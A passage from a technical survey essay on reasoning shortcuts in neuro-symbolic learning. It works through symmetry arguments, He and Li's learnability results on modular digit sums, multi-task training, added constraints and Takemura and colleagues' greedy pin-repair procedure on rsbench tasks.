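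Shortcuts that merge concepts have no inverse, so they lie outside the group. With complete data and a shared extractor, however, it is enough to check the symmetries. This can be shown in a few lines that are in neither paper. Suppose a surviving grounding reads two different symbols, u and v, as the same symbol w. For any other symbol b,

β(u, b) = β(w, α(b)) = β(v, b),

and the same holds with the positions reversed. Replacing u by v therefore never changes a label, wherever it occurs. So exchanging u and v throughout is a symmetry. If the tasks have no symmetry in common except the identity, they have no merging shortcut in common either (for several tasks, β stands for the whole list of labels). With incomplete data this fails. In the three-digit example, the only shortcut for 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2 reads both 0 and 2 as 1, yet exchanging 0 and 2 would turn the first sum into 2 + 1.

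Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf use the group to make a model's predictions show which concepts it can't determine. They average its concept predictions over all the symmetries, which leaves the label probabilities unchanged and spreads the probability evenly over the combinations that the labels can't distinguish. With several tasks, the average must cover only the symmetries they all share. Averaging over the swap would turn a confident (1, 1) into equal probabilities for (1, 1) and (0, 0). The exclusive-or would still be right, but the probability of the correct "and" would drop to one half.

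### Networks that hedge

A network can also divide its probability among several groundings. Under Proposition 3 of the May 2023 paper and the two assumptions, the perfect solutions for DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss are the blends of committed ones. A blend stays perfect because both methods sum probabilities over concept combinations. If two groundings each give the correct label probability 1, a blend with weights λ and 1 − λ gives it probability λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 1 = 1.

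Marconato and colleagues state this for a single task, but it extends to joint training. The average loss is zero only if each task's correct label has probability 1, so the network can put probability only on combinations that are right for every task. The perfect solutions are therefore the blends of the mappings that fit every task. Blending a shortcut that fits only exclusive-or with one that fits only "and" doesn't work, because each would lower the probability of a correct label in the other's task. If the identity is the only mapping that fits every task, a network that fits them all perfectly must predict the true concepts with certainty on the training data.

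DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss usually predict each concept independently of the others, which prevents the network from expressing some blends. For the exclusive-or of two symbols, a blend of half (0, 1) and half (1, 0) would be a perfect solution. But a network that gives each symbol an independent 50% chance of being 1 spreads its probability evenly over all four pairs, so the correct label gets a probability of only one half. For the rule "or", the same network can express a blend of (1, 0) and (1, 1), because only the second symbol is uncertain. Independence can only remove blends, so if joint training leaves a single solution without it, that solution is still the only one with it.

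In Logic Tensor Networks, a blend of two perfect solutions may not be perfect. The paper's counterexample is the rule "C₁ or C₂", whose truth value is a + b − ab when the two concepts are true to degrees a and b. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, but an equal blend of them, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.75. So when two solutions remain after joint training, the infinitely many blends of them need not remain too.

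A 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, explained in the survey, shows that the guarantee for a single survivor still holds there. The theorem requires that blending two concept combinations with different labels always lowers the model's confidence in its top label. In digit addition, for example, a blend of (0, 1) and (0, 2) can't give full confidence to either 1 or 2. According to the survey, DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss, and Logic Tensor Networks with standard fuzzy operators meet this requirement. For these methods, if no committed shortcut exists, every extractor that fits the labels perfectly has found the true concepts. The theorem keeps both of the earlier assumptions, so it doesn't cover the amber light, where a blend can fit the labels as well as the true concepts even though no committed shortcut does.

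## 2025: tasks that are ambiguous alone and unambiguous together

If only one grounding fits every task, a network that predicts all the labels correctly has learned the right concepts. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, NeurIPS 2025) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run. He and Li used the test to find pairs of tasks that leave the concepts ambiguous when a network trains on either one alone, but determine them when it trains on both.

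### Naming the clusters

The test only works for a restricted kind of network, because an unrestricted one can fit even digit addition with wrong concepts. He and Li consider only networks that assign two images the same concept exactly when the images show the same concept. The images then fall into L clusters, one for each concept, and the network only has to learn which concept each cluster represents, such as which is 4 and which is 9. This is stricter than using a shared per-symbol extractor, because it also rules out assigning two different digits the same concept. He and Li justify the restriction by pre-training, which can group similar images before any labels are used.

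Naming the clusters is a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a program must assign values to variables without breaking given rules. Here the variables are the clusters and the values are the concept names. Each training example adds the rule that the names of its clusters must produce its label. In digit addition, if a pair of 0s has the sum 0, their cluster must be named 0. If a 0 and a 1 have the sum 1, the second cluster must then be named 1, and so on. Each solution is a grounding that fits all the training examples, and He and Li list the solutions with Choco, an open-source constraint solver. The solver needs only a record of which clusters occur together and with what label, not the images.

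### When a task is learnable

The concept error is the share of symbols that the network misreads. He and Li call a task learnable if, with enough examples, training can push this error below any chosen level with high probability. Their main theorem is that, under the cluster restriction, a task is learnable if and only if its constraint problem has exactly one solution.

If there are two solutions, both predict every label correctly, so no amount of further data can tell them apart. If there is only one, the theorem also gives a sufficient number of examples. Let B be the set of concept combinations that can occur and κ the probability of the rarest one. The concept error is at most ε if the number of training examples N satisfies

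N > (1/κ) log(|B|/ε).

The proof bounds the probability that the training data miss a combination. N random examples miss a particular combination with probability at most (1 − κ)ᴺ ≤ e^(−κN). There are |B| combinations, so the probability of missing at least one is at most |B|e^(−κN), which the condition on N makes smaller than ε. If the data include every combination, only the correct naming fits them.

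For digit addition with all 100 ordered pairs equally likely, |B| is 100 and κ is 1/100, so an ε of 1% requires about 921 examples. The proof shows that with at least 99% probability the data contain every pair and the concept error is exactly zero, which differs slightly from the theorem's wording. The bound is higher than addition needs, because the ten pairs of equal digits are enough to fix all ten names. The bound rises when some combinations are rare, and would be about 92,000 examples if the rarest pair had a probability of 1 in 10,000.

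When a task has several solutions, He and Li define the disagreement d as the number of concepts, out of L, on which the solutions differ. The intended grounding is one of the solutions, so any concept on which they all agree is correct in all of them. Only the other d concepts can be wrong, so the average concept error over all solutions is at most d/L. For exclusive-or, the solutions differ on both symbols, so d/L is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

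The proof treats all concepts as equally common. Suppose the solutions disagree only on 0 and 9, but these two digits make up 60% of the images. A network that swaps them has a concept error of 60%, although d/L is 20%. This kind of training is known to produce uneven errors, and *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Tsamoura, Wang and Roth, 2025) studies large differences in error rate between classes.

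### Sums with a remainder

He and Li's main example is modular addition. The input is two images of digits from 0 to 9, and the label is the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number k, the modulus. For example, a 7 and a 9 have the label 0 when k = 4, because their sum is 16. When every pair occurs in the data, the solver finds 28,800 solutions for k = 2, 144 for k = 4 and 2 for k = 9. The paper doesn't explain these numbers, but a short calculation reproduces them.

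Suppose a grounding α gives every pair (a, b) the correct label. For each digit a, let δ(a) be the remainder of α(a) − a after division by k, which is the network's error in reading a, modulo k. Then δ(a) + δ(b) must be a multiple of k for every pair.

1. Pairing a digit with itself shows that 2δ(a) is a multiple of k.
2. Adding δ(b) to δ(a) also gives a multiple of k, so δ(b) and δ(a) must be equal.
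3. All ten digits therefore share the same shift s, and 2s is a multiple of k. The shift is 0 or, if k is even, it can also be k/2.

Digits with the same remainder when divided by k form a group. A grounding moves every group onto the group s places further on and may shuffle the digits inside it. For k = 2 the groups are the five even and the five odd digits. Shift 0 gives 5! × 5! = 14,400 groundings, and shift 1, which exchanges even and odd, gives another 14,400. For k = 3 the groups have four, three and three digits, and only shift 0 is possible, which gives 4! × 3! × 3! = 864 groundings. For k = 4 a shift of 2 would move 0, 4 and 8 onto 2 and 6, giving two digits the same name. Only shift 0 remains, with 3! × 3! × 2! × 2! = 144 groundings.

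The counts and disagreements in the table match the paper's for every k. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the share of digits misread, averaged over all solutions, if every digit is equally common.

| k | Sizes of the groups | Possible shifts | Solutions | Disagreement d | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 1 | 28,800 | 10 | 90% |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 0 | 864 | 10 | 70% |
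| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0 | 144 | 10 | 60% |
| 5 | five of 2 | 0 | 32 | 10 | 50% |
| 6 | four of 2, two of 1 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 40% |
| 7 | three of 2, four of 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 30% |
| 8 | two of 2, six of 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 9 | one of 2, eight of 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 10 | ten of 1 | 0, 5 | 2 | 10 | 50% |

If m digits are shuffled at random, each stays in place with probability 1/m, so on average one of them does. Solutions with shift 0 therefore read an average of one digit per group correctly, or k digits out of ten. Solutions with any other shift read none correctly.

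### Why disagreement predicts error better than the number of solutions

He and Li compare k = 8 with k = 10. With k = 8 there are four solutions, because the digits 0 and 8 can be swapped or not, and so can 1 and 9. The other six digits are always right. With k = 10 there are only two solutions, the correct one and one that gets all ten digits wrong by adding 5 to each and wrapping around after 9. Although k = 8 has more solutions, its d/L is 0.4, compared with 1 for k = 10. He and Li's conference poster says that the expected concept error depends on the disagreement rather than on the number of solutions.

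Their theorem supports only half of this, because d/L is an upper limit and the theorem alone doesn't rule out a much lower average. With complete data there is also a lower limit, which the paper doesn't mention. Suppose some solution τ misreads a digit. Applying τ after any solution that reads this digit correctly gives another solution, which misreads it. Different solutions that read it correctly give different solutions that misread it, so at least half of all solutions misread the digit. The average error is therefore at least d/(2L).

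The disagreement thus determines the average error to within a factor of two, while the number of solutions can be almost anything. A task in which one group of five digits can be shuffled freely has 120 solutions, d = 5, and an average error of 40%, whereas the two solutions for k = 10 have an average error of 50%.

Disagreement is still a coarse measure. It is 10 for k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, while the average error ranges from 50% to 90%. The average error also doesn't show which solution a training run will find, and there is no reason to expect that solution to be random.

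### Combining two moduli

Joint training keeps only the groundings that satisfy every task. He and Li apply this to the cluster names. They state in Corollary 3.8 that several tasks become learnable together if their combined constraint problem has a unique solution. For a combination to help, they require that the tasks share concepts and that the combined disagreement is lower than each task's own.

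Simple arithmetic, which isn't in the paper, shows which pairs of modular sums work. If two sums leave the same remainder after division by 2 and also after division by 3, their difference is a multiple of 2 and 3, and therefore of 6. The remainder after division by 6 also determines the other two remainders. In general, two labels together contain exactly the same information as one label whose modulus is the least common multiple of theirs, so the table above also gives the answer for pairs.

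- The moduli 2 and 3 act like 6. They leave 16 solutions, and the disagreement falls from 10 to 8. The network can still exchange 0 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9, but 4 and 5 are fixed.
- The moduli 2 and 4 act like 4. Anyone who knows the remainder after division by 4 already knows whether the sum is odd or even, so the second task adds nothing.
- The moduli 2 and 5 act like 10. Of 28,800 solutions for one and 32 for the other, only 2 survive, but these two disagree on all ten digits. Judged by the count, this is a huge improvement, yet by He and Li's criterion it is none, and the average error is no better than with 5 alone.
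- The moduli 3 and 4 act like 12, and only the intended grounding survives.

A pair is sufficient exactly when its least common multiple is greater than 10. The table shows that there are always at least two solutions when it is 10 or less. When it is greater than 10, all ten digits leave different remainders on division by it, so the digits can't be shuffled and only a shift could give a second solution. The shift would be half the least common multiple, which would have to be even and therefore at least 12, so the shift would be at least 6. A shift of 6 to 9 moves one of the digits 1 to 4 onto 10, and a shift of 10 or more moves 0 to 10 or above, so neither gives only digits. Of the 36 pairs of different moduli from 2 to 10, 26 meet the condition, and the paper's solver also finds a single solution for each of them.

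### What the trained networks learned

He and Li trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on MNIST and on KMNIST, a similar dataset of handwritten Japanese characters. They repeated the experiments with a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes stood for a digit, so an airplane, for example, meant 0. Each experiment used five random seeds.

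The main training method is a form of abductive learning. Given a label, a program works out which concepts could explain it, and the network then trains on these explanations. For each example, He and Li used up to 16 of the most likely explanations.

The first experiments varied the amount of data from about 10 to 10,000 examples. For ordinary addition, which has one solution, the network learned the concepts as the data grew. For modular sums with high disagreement, concept accuracy stayed low even with many examples. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the ambiguous tasks were also much harder to optimize, and two other training methods gave similar results. Addition and multiplication with numbers of up to four digits stayed learnable.

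The experiments on pairs used 120,000 examples and covered all moduli from 2 to 9. The table shows the reported label and concept accuracy for some of the pairs.

| Moduli | Acts like | Solutions | d | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 16 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 144 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 2 and 5 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2 and 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
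| 3 and 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 3 and 4 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Of the 28 pairs of different moduli from 2 to 9, all 20 with a least common multiple above 10 reached a concept accuracy of 0.99, and none of the other eight got above 0.93. This strongly supports the theory, at least for images as simple as MNIST digits.

The concept accuracies in the ambiguous cases are probably too high. With k = 2 alone, the paper reports 0.33, but its confusion matrix, which shows how often the network read each digit as each other digit, has almost every even digit read as 9 and every odd digit read as 0, which is nearly always wrong. The exception is the digit 2, which appears to be right 83% of the time. Similarly, 3 appears to be right 83% of the time for k = 3, and 4 appears to be right 84% of the time for k = 4. The evaluation probably counted the modulus as a third symbol in every example,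 and this symbol is always correct. The published code does pass the modulus to the rules in the same list as the digits. For k = 2, the digit 2 appears on average 0.2 times per example and the modulus once, so if only the modulus were read correctly, the accuracy on 2 would be 1/1.2, or 0.83. If this explanation is right, the accuracy on the digits alone is (3c − 1)/2, where c is the reported concept accuracy.

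After this correction, the results are close to the average errors calculated above. The accuracy on digits is about 0% for k = 2, 30% for k = 3 and 40% for k = 4. It is 58% for the pair 2 and 3, compared with a calculated 60%, and about 90% for the pair 3 and 9, which matches the calculation.

The confusion matrices show that the network trained with k = 3 alone read every digit as 0, 7 or 8. It read 0, 3, 6 and 9 as 0, it read 1, 4 and 7 as 7, and it read 2, 5 and 8 as 8. With k = 4 alone, it used only 0, 6, 7 and 9. When the same network trained on both tasks, it read each digit correctly at least 94% of the time. In an example from the appendix, the network got all ten digits wrong when trained with k = 2 alone and several wrong with k = 7 alone. When trained on both, it got each digit right in at least 98% of cases.

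The matrix for 2 and 3 doesn't fit the theory so well. The surviving groundings should only confuse digits that differ by 6, but the network read 1 as 4 in 59% of cases and 4 as 4 equally often. In a perfect fit, one of these digits must be read as odd and the other as even, so even an average over several perfect runs couldn't produce these percentages. The run in the figure must have fitted the labels imperfectly, which is hard to reconcile with the label accuracy of 0.98 reported elsewhere for the same pair. The pair 2 and 6, which also acts like 6, illustrates the theory more clearly. There the network read 7 as 1 and 3 as 9 almost every time, and it read 4 and 5 correctly.

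### When training misses the only solution

He and Li's theorem is about networks that reach the lowest possible loss, but in one of their tasks the network didn't reach it. With k = 5 alone, label accuracy was only 0.49, although perfect solutions exist.

Even when the solution is unique, training may not find it. In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (2026) study a simplified model with fixed image features and concepts that are either true or false. Its update rule comes from the method He and Li used in their main experiments. For each example, the method takes all explanations that satisfy the rules, weights them by the network's current predictions and trains the network towards the weighted average. It does this separately for each example, but all examples share one network, so a consistent mistake can reinforce itself. Gao and Jiang prove that training can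 settle into a stable state with wrong concepts even if only the true concepts satisfy all the constraints. In their image experiments, some randomly initialized runs ended in such a state.

This kind of failure is easier to detect than a reasoning shortcut because the network's predictions violate some of the constraints, which a developer can see by checking the training labels.

### What the clustering assumption hides

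The theory depends on the restriction that different clusters must have different names. Without it, k = 2 would have 19,531,250 solutions instead of the 28,800 counted in the paper. The networks in the experiments did not satisfy this restriction. A network that reads 0, 3, 6 and 9 all as 0 has given four clusters the same name.

Merging can also increase the disagreement. With k = 8, a network could add 4 to every digit and subtract 8 if the result is 8 or more. It would then read 0 as 4, 1 as 5, 4 as 0, 8 as 4 and 9 as 5. Every sum changes by a multiple of 8, so all the labels are right even though all ten digits are wrong. According to the d/L bound, the concept accuracy for k = 8 can't fall below 60% on average, but this network scores 0%. The bound is correct for the networks that the theorem covers, but any ordinary shared extractor could learn this grounding, which violates it. The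 same can happen with k = 6, and so with the pair 2 and 3.

The conclusion that a set of tasks has only one solution is more robust, because with complete data a merging shortcut can satisfy all the tasks only if some wrong relabeling does too. The rule about least common multiples above 10 therefore also holds for networks that can merge digits.

With incomplete data this is no longer true. In the earlier three-digit example, the only shortcut merges 0 and 2, so a solver that requires different names would report a unique solution even though a shared extractor could still learn the shortcut. He and Li's sample bound avoids this case by assuming that every combination compatible with a label has some chance of occurring, which would include 1 + 1 = 2. But their procedure for finding solutions accepts any training set, and a user may not check the assumption.

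In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) also treat shortcuts as a constraint problem, and they too restrict most of their analysis to one-to-one groundings. They argue that this restriction loses nothing when the intended grounding is the only valid one. The three-digit example shows that the restriction is safe only if the check for other valid groundings included those that merge concepts. Their program can search for both one-to-one and merging groundings, and they report both in their experiments.

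The assumption also requires much of the recognition problem to be solved beforehand. To do this, He and Li pre-trained LeNet without labels. For the photographs, they started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, some of whose categories resemble those in CIFAR-10. Handwritten digits separate fairly well into clusters, but other data may not. If pre-training put 7s with a crossbar and 7s without one into different clusters, there would be more clusters than concepts, and a rule that every cluster needs its own name would exclude the correct answer. For concepts such as "the road ahead is clear", the images might not form clusters at all. He and Li acknowledge that extending the theory to networks without this clustering property is an open problem.

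### Could more tasks produce a scaling law?

He and Li suggest that collecting very many tasks and training on them together could improve learnability and "potentially introduce a 'scaling law'" for neuro-symbolic learning. The term comes from research on language models, whose error falls predictably as the model, the data and the computing power grow. They had already raised the idea in the paper's March 2025 preprint.

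The experiments never combine more than two tasks, so they don't test this, but for modular sums we can calculate what would happen. The table shows the concept error averaged over every choice of one to four different moduli from 2 to 10. As before, the calculation assumes that every pair of digits occurs, that all digits are equally common and that each surviving one-to-one grounding is equally likely.

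| Number of tasks | Possible choices | Choices with one solution | Average concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 47% |
| 2 | 36 | 26 | 11% |
| 3 | 84 | 81 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 126 | 126 | 0% |

The error falls quickly, so the basic idea holds for this family of tasks, but the decline isn't gradual as a scaling law describes. For any particular choice of tasks, each new task either removes some of the remaining groundings or has no effect, and adding more than four tasks doesn't reduce the error further.

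For other families of tasks, adding more wouldn't help at all. Suppose every task is only to decide whether certain digits in the input are equal, such as the first two or all three. Any one-to-one renaming of the ten digits leaves all the answers unchanged. There are 3,628,800 such renamings, and on average they get 90% of the digits wrong. Adding more tasks of this type wouldn't change either number. More tasks help only if they differ in the right way, and a curve plotted against the number of tasks doesn't show this.

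Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey that someone has to collect labels for every extra task, and that it may not be obvious how to construct a natural task that removes all the shortcuts. Both problems are trivial for modular sums, because a program given the digits can compute any number of labels. In driving, someone would have to find new questions about the same scenes and then answer them for thousands of images.

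Generating tasks automatically would reduce the effort, but wouldn't alone provide the right variety. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes a generator that varies how complicated the rules look, for instance by changing how many regions of the input have their own rules. Its designers explicitly don't assume that these settings correspond to formal learnability. Someone would still have to check which groundings the generated tasks have in common to find a set that determines the concepts.

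## Adding rules to a single knowledge base

A designer who can't find a second task for the same inputs may still be able to write more rules for the first one. Marconato and colleagues call this the most direct way to eliminate unintended concepts, for instance by asking a domain expert for further constraints. It also requires no new labels. Whether it works depends on which concept combinations the new rules forbid.

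### Two senses of "redundant"

A rule is logically redundant if it follows from the existing rules. In digit addition, "if the sum is 0, both digits are 0" follows from Y = C₁ + C₂. Every combination of digits and sum that satisfies the old rule also satisfies the new one, so adding the new rule eliminates no groundings. A second task is useless for the same reason when its label follows from the first task's label.

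Such a rule can still affect training if the method uses fuzzy logic. Suppose two rules are true to degrees 0.9 and 0.6, and the method multiplies these values to get 0.54. Listing the second rule twice gives 0.324. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the product, the repeated rule counts twice. Fuzzy logic that takes the minimum instead gives 0.6 in both cases. DeepProbLog's probabilities don't change either, because the same concept combinations satisfy a rule whether it appears once or twice. Repetition, like task weights in joint training, can't remove a shortcut, but it may change which solution a run reaches. It also shifts the compromise when no perfect solution exists.

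A new rule can also remove shortcuts when it constrains concepts that the existing rules already cover, though it may look redundant. In the self-driving example, the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and one shortcut labels both as a red light. A rule that a light is never red and green at once doesn't change when the car must stop. But if the training data contain a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light, the shortcut labels that scene as both red and green, which the new rule forbids.

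Suppose the light is red, green or off, with or without a pedestrian. Of these six scenes, four have the label "stop" and two have the label "go". Of the eight possible outputs, six lead to "stop" and two to "go", so an unrestricted extractor can read the six scenes in 6⁴ × 2² = 5,184 ways that give correct labels. The new rule forbids two of the "stop" outputs, which reduces the number to 4⁴ × 2² = 1,024. One of the remaining shortcuts never reports a red light and instead reports a pedestrian whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, so an ambulance using it would wait at every red light.

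A rule about concepts alone works like a second task in which every input has the same label, "allowed". He and Li mention such tasks, for example generating code that must always follow a syntax, and point out that the label can then be left out. The rule therefore needs no annotation.

### Rules that exclude the intended concepts

Marconato and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to constrain the knowledge without also ruling out the intended concepts. This can happen with the traffic-light rule, which forbids "red and green". Some junctions have a green arrow for turning traffic beside a red main light. If the dataset contains such a scene and the annotators count the arrow as a green light, the correct reading breaks the rule. The network can still predict the label "stop" by outputting only "red". Every perfect solution is then a shortcut, as with the mistaken rule for "and" in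 joint training.

A new rule about concepts can safely forbid only combinations that never occur in the training data, because the intended grounding outputs every combination that does occur and would violate a rule that forbade one. If all combinations occur, no safe rule about concepts can help remove shortcuts. For example, if the training data for exclusive-or includes all four pairs, a rule that forbids any of them also forbids the correct concepts for some input.

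A second label doesn't have this limit. Adding "and" as a second label to exclusive-or, for instance, removes the swap of 0 and 1 without forbidding any pair. Extra rules work best when the existing rules allow combinations of concepts that never occur, while extra tasks can work even when every combination is possible. For this reason, and because experts may not be available to write more rules, Marconato and colleagues consider multi-task learning more practical.

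### When the knowledge is too weak

Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, define the shortcut risk as the expected error on concepts minus the expected error on labels, so it is positive when the model predicts labels better than concepts. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, Yang and colleagues proved that this risk has no upper bound when the complexity of the knowledge is too low. The survey adds that a designer can raise the complexity with more specialized constraints, where that is feasible.

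The concept loss can have no upper bound when it is a loss like the negative logarithm of a probability. If an extractor reports 3 and 6 with near certainty when the digits are 4 and 5, its concept loss is enormous but its loss on the sum is almost zero. The theorem concerns knowledge that is too weak, so it doesn't imply that any particular new rule will help. For example, adding "if the sum is 0, both digits are 0" lengthens a knowledge base without removing any shortcuts.

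He and Li object that a low shortcut risk doesn't guarantee a low concept error. A model that gets 40% of labels and 40% of concepts wrong has a shortcut risk of zero, since the two errors cancel. Their measure, the disagreement among surviving groundings, shows which concepts the rules don't determine, which is more useful to someone deciding what to add.

### Four symbols and two sums

Takemura and colleagues start from the surviving groundings too, and ask which constraints would leave only the intended one. In their first example, a network must learn to name four kinds of symbol, n₀, n₁, n₂ and n₃, whose true values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Writing φ for the naming, the constraints are

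φ(n₀) + φ(n₃) = 3 and φ(n₁) + φ(n₂) = 3.

Each name must be used exactly once. The pair n₀ and n₃ can be (0, 3), (3, 0), (1, 2) or (2, 1), and the other two symbols take the two remaining names in either order. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 solutions. The table shows which of them remain after each of two possible additions to the knowledge base.

| φ(n₀) | φ(n₁) | φ(n₂) | φ(n₃) | Fits φ(n₁) = 1 | Fits φ(n₀) + φ(n₁) = 1 |
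|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | no | yes |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | no | no |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | no |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes | no |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no | no |

The first addition is a pin, a constraint that fixes one symbol to its correct value. Pinning n₁ leaves two solutions, the intended one and another that swaps 0 and 3. Pinning n₀ as well leaves only the intended solution.

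The paper's main text gives four solutions after the first pin, but the worked example in the appendix to Takemura and colleagues' extended version gives two, as does the table. Four is correct if the network can give two symbols the same name. Such a network starts with 16 solutions, and the first pin leaves (1, 1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2, 1) in addition to those two. The second pin also removes these extra solutions.

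Two pins are also the minimum here. A question about one symbol has four possible answers, so at best it splits the eight candidates into four groups of two, and separating the remaining two takes a second question. In general, with r names and k shortcuts, any strategy needs at least log_r(k + 1) questions, rounded up, to guarantee success.

The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, adds one more labeled sum, a 0 and a 1 with the sum 1. This also reduces the eight solutions to two, although it doesn't reveal the value of any symbol. A further sum, φ(n₀) + φ(n₂) = 2, leaves only the intended naming. So constraints that relate symbols to each other can rule out as many solutions as pins, if they connect symbols that the old constraints didn't.

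### Why checking swaps is not enough

Takemura and colleagues prove that if the intended naming is the only solution, swapping any two names in it must break some constraint. Otherwise the swapped version would be a second solution. This necessary condition is quick to check, because ten digits allow only 45 swaps, compared with 3,628,800 one-to-one renamings. The four-symbol example fails the check because swapping the names 1 and 2 leaves both sums at 3.

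Passing is not sufficient. Their counterexample has three symbols with true values 0, 1 and 2 and two constraints, under which n₁ comes one step after n₀ and n₂ one step after n₁, with 0 following 2:

φ(n₁) = φ(n₀) + 1 and φ(n₂) = φ(n₁) + 1, both modulo 3.

Swapping any two symbols in the intended naming violates the constraints. Swapping 0 and 1 gives (1, 0, 2), where 1 is followed by 0 instead of 2. Swapping 0 and 2 gives (2, 1, 0), where 2 is followed by 1 instead of 0. Swapping 1 and 2 gives (0, 2, 1), where 0 is followed by 2 instead of 1. However, (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy both constraints, because the constraints fix the cyclic order of the symbols but not which symbol comes first.

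The check can also miss several swaps made at once. Under the one-to-one restriction, MNIST-EvenOdd, which contains sums of two even or two odd digits, has exactly one shortcut, which swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. Any one of these swaps alone changes at least one sum, but all five together preserve every sum. For example, 0 + 6 becomes 5 + 1, which is also 6.

Takemura and colleagues also consider whether the constraints connect all the symbols, directly or through other symbols. This doesn't determine whether the solution is unique either. In the three-symbol example, all the symbols are connected, but two shortcuts remain. In MNIST-Half, which has the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, no constraint links the digits 0 and 1 to the digits 2, 3 and 4, yet only one naming fits if each name is used once. They leave open which conditions would guarantee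 a unique solution.

A pin removes exactly those shortcuts that misread the pinned symbol, so the number of pins a designer needs depends on which symbols each shortcut misreads, not only on how many solutions there are. Both rotations misread all three symbols, so pinning any one of them is enough. In the four-symbol example, one shortcut misreads only n₁ and n₂ and another misreads only n₀ and n₃, so no single pin removes both. A set of pins is sufficient when every shortcut misreads at least one pinned symbol, but finding the smallest such set is hard in general.

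### Greedy repair

Takemura and colleagues turn this into a procedure that doesn't look for the smallest set. The designer supplies the constraints and the intended naming, and a solver repeats the following steps.

1. Search for a naming that satisfies all the constraints and differs from the intended one. If there is none, stop.
2. Choose a symbol on which the two namings differ.
3. Add a constraint that gives this symbol its intended value, and return to step 1.

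Each round removes at least the shortcut that the solver has just found, and never the intended naming. If there are k shortcuts, the procedure therefore ends after at most k rounds. The number of symbols is a tighter limit on the rounds that add a constraint, though the paper doesn't state it. Each of these rounds pins a new symbol, because a pinned symbol can't differ from its intended value again.

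They tested the procedure on eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite for reasoning shortcuts, and compared it with adding pins at random. The repairs allowed two outputs to share a name. The solver stopped counting at 10,000 solutions, and a run counted as a failure if shortcuts remained after 100 rounds.

| Task | Outputs to name | Shortcuts, names may repeat | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Pins, greedy | Pins, random |
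|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (rendered objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed | 7.1 on average, 80% of runs |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 | failed |
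| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed | failed |

On the digit tasks, pinning one digit also constrains others, because the sums link them. The 35 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd match the earlier count of 36 surviving readings, one of which is correct. Pinning one digit in each half determines the rest of that half, so two pins are enough for all ten digits.

Greedy repair added 21 pins for 21 outputs on BDD-OIA and eight pins for eight outputs on Kandinsky. Each pin specifies the correct value of one output, so the repaired knowledge base contains the answer. Writing these rules requires already knowing what each output should mean, which training on labels was supposed to provide, so in practice a pin is a concept annotation. A smaller set of pins might exist for BDD-OIA, since the procedure doesn't look for one, but the result gives no evidence of it.

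Greedy repair shouldn't be able to fail on SDD-OIA or CLE4EVR under the published procedure. SDD-OIA has 21 outputs, so 21 pins always suffice, however weak the constraints are, and 100 rounds are more than enough to add them. The same argument applies to the eight outputs of CLE4EVR. Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure on SDD-OIA to weak constraints, which leave so many solutions that each pin removes too few, and they call it consistent with the difficulty of finding a minimal repair. But greedy repair can easily find some repair, even though finding the smallest may be hard. The code or the encoding of these tasks presumably differs from the published procedure, so the failures are weak evidence about whether these tasks can be repaired.

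The large counts may also not hold for the full datasets. For the digit tasks, the constraints are the actual arithmetic rules. For the two driving tasks, Takemura and colleagues derived them from eight scenes that they wrote by hand, covering traffic lights, obstacles and free lanes. They used four samples for CLE4EVR and two for Kandinsky, where they also reduced the concepts from 18 to 8. The real datasets contain more combinations, which could remove some of the shortcuts, so the full BDD-OIA dataset might need fewer than the 21 pins found with the eight scenes.

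### BDD-OIA: many rules and still no unique answer

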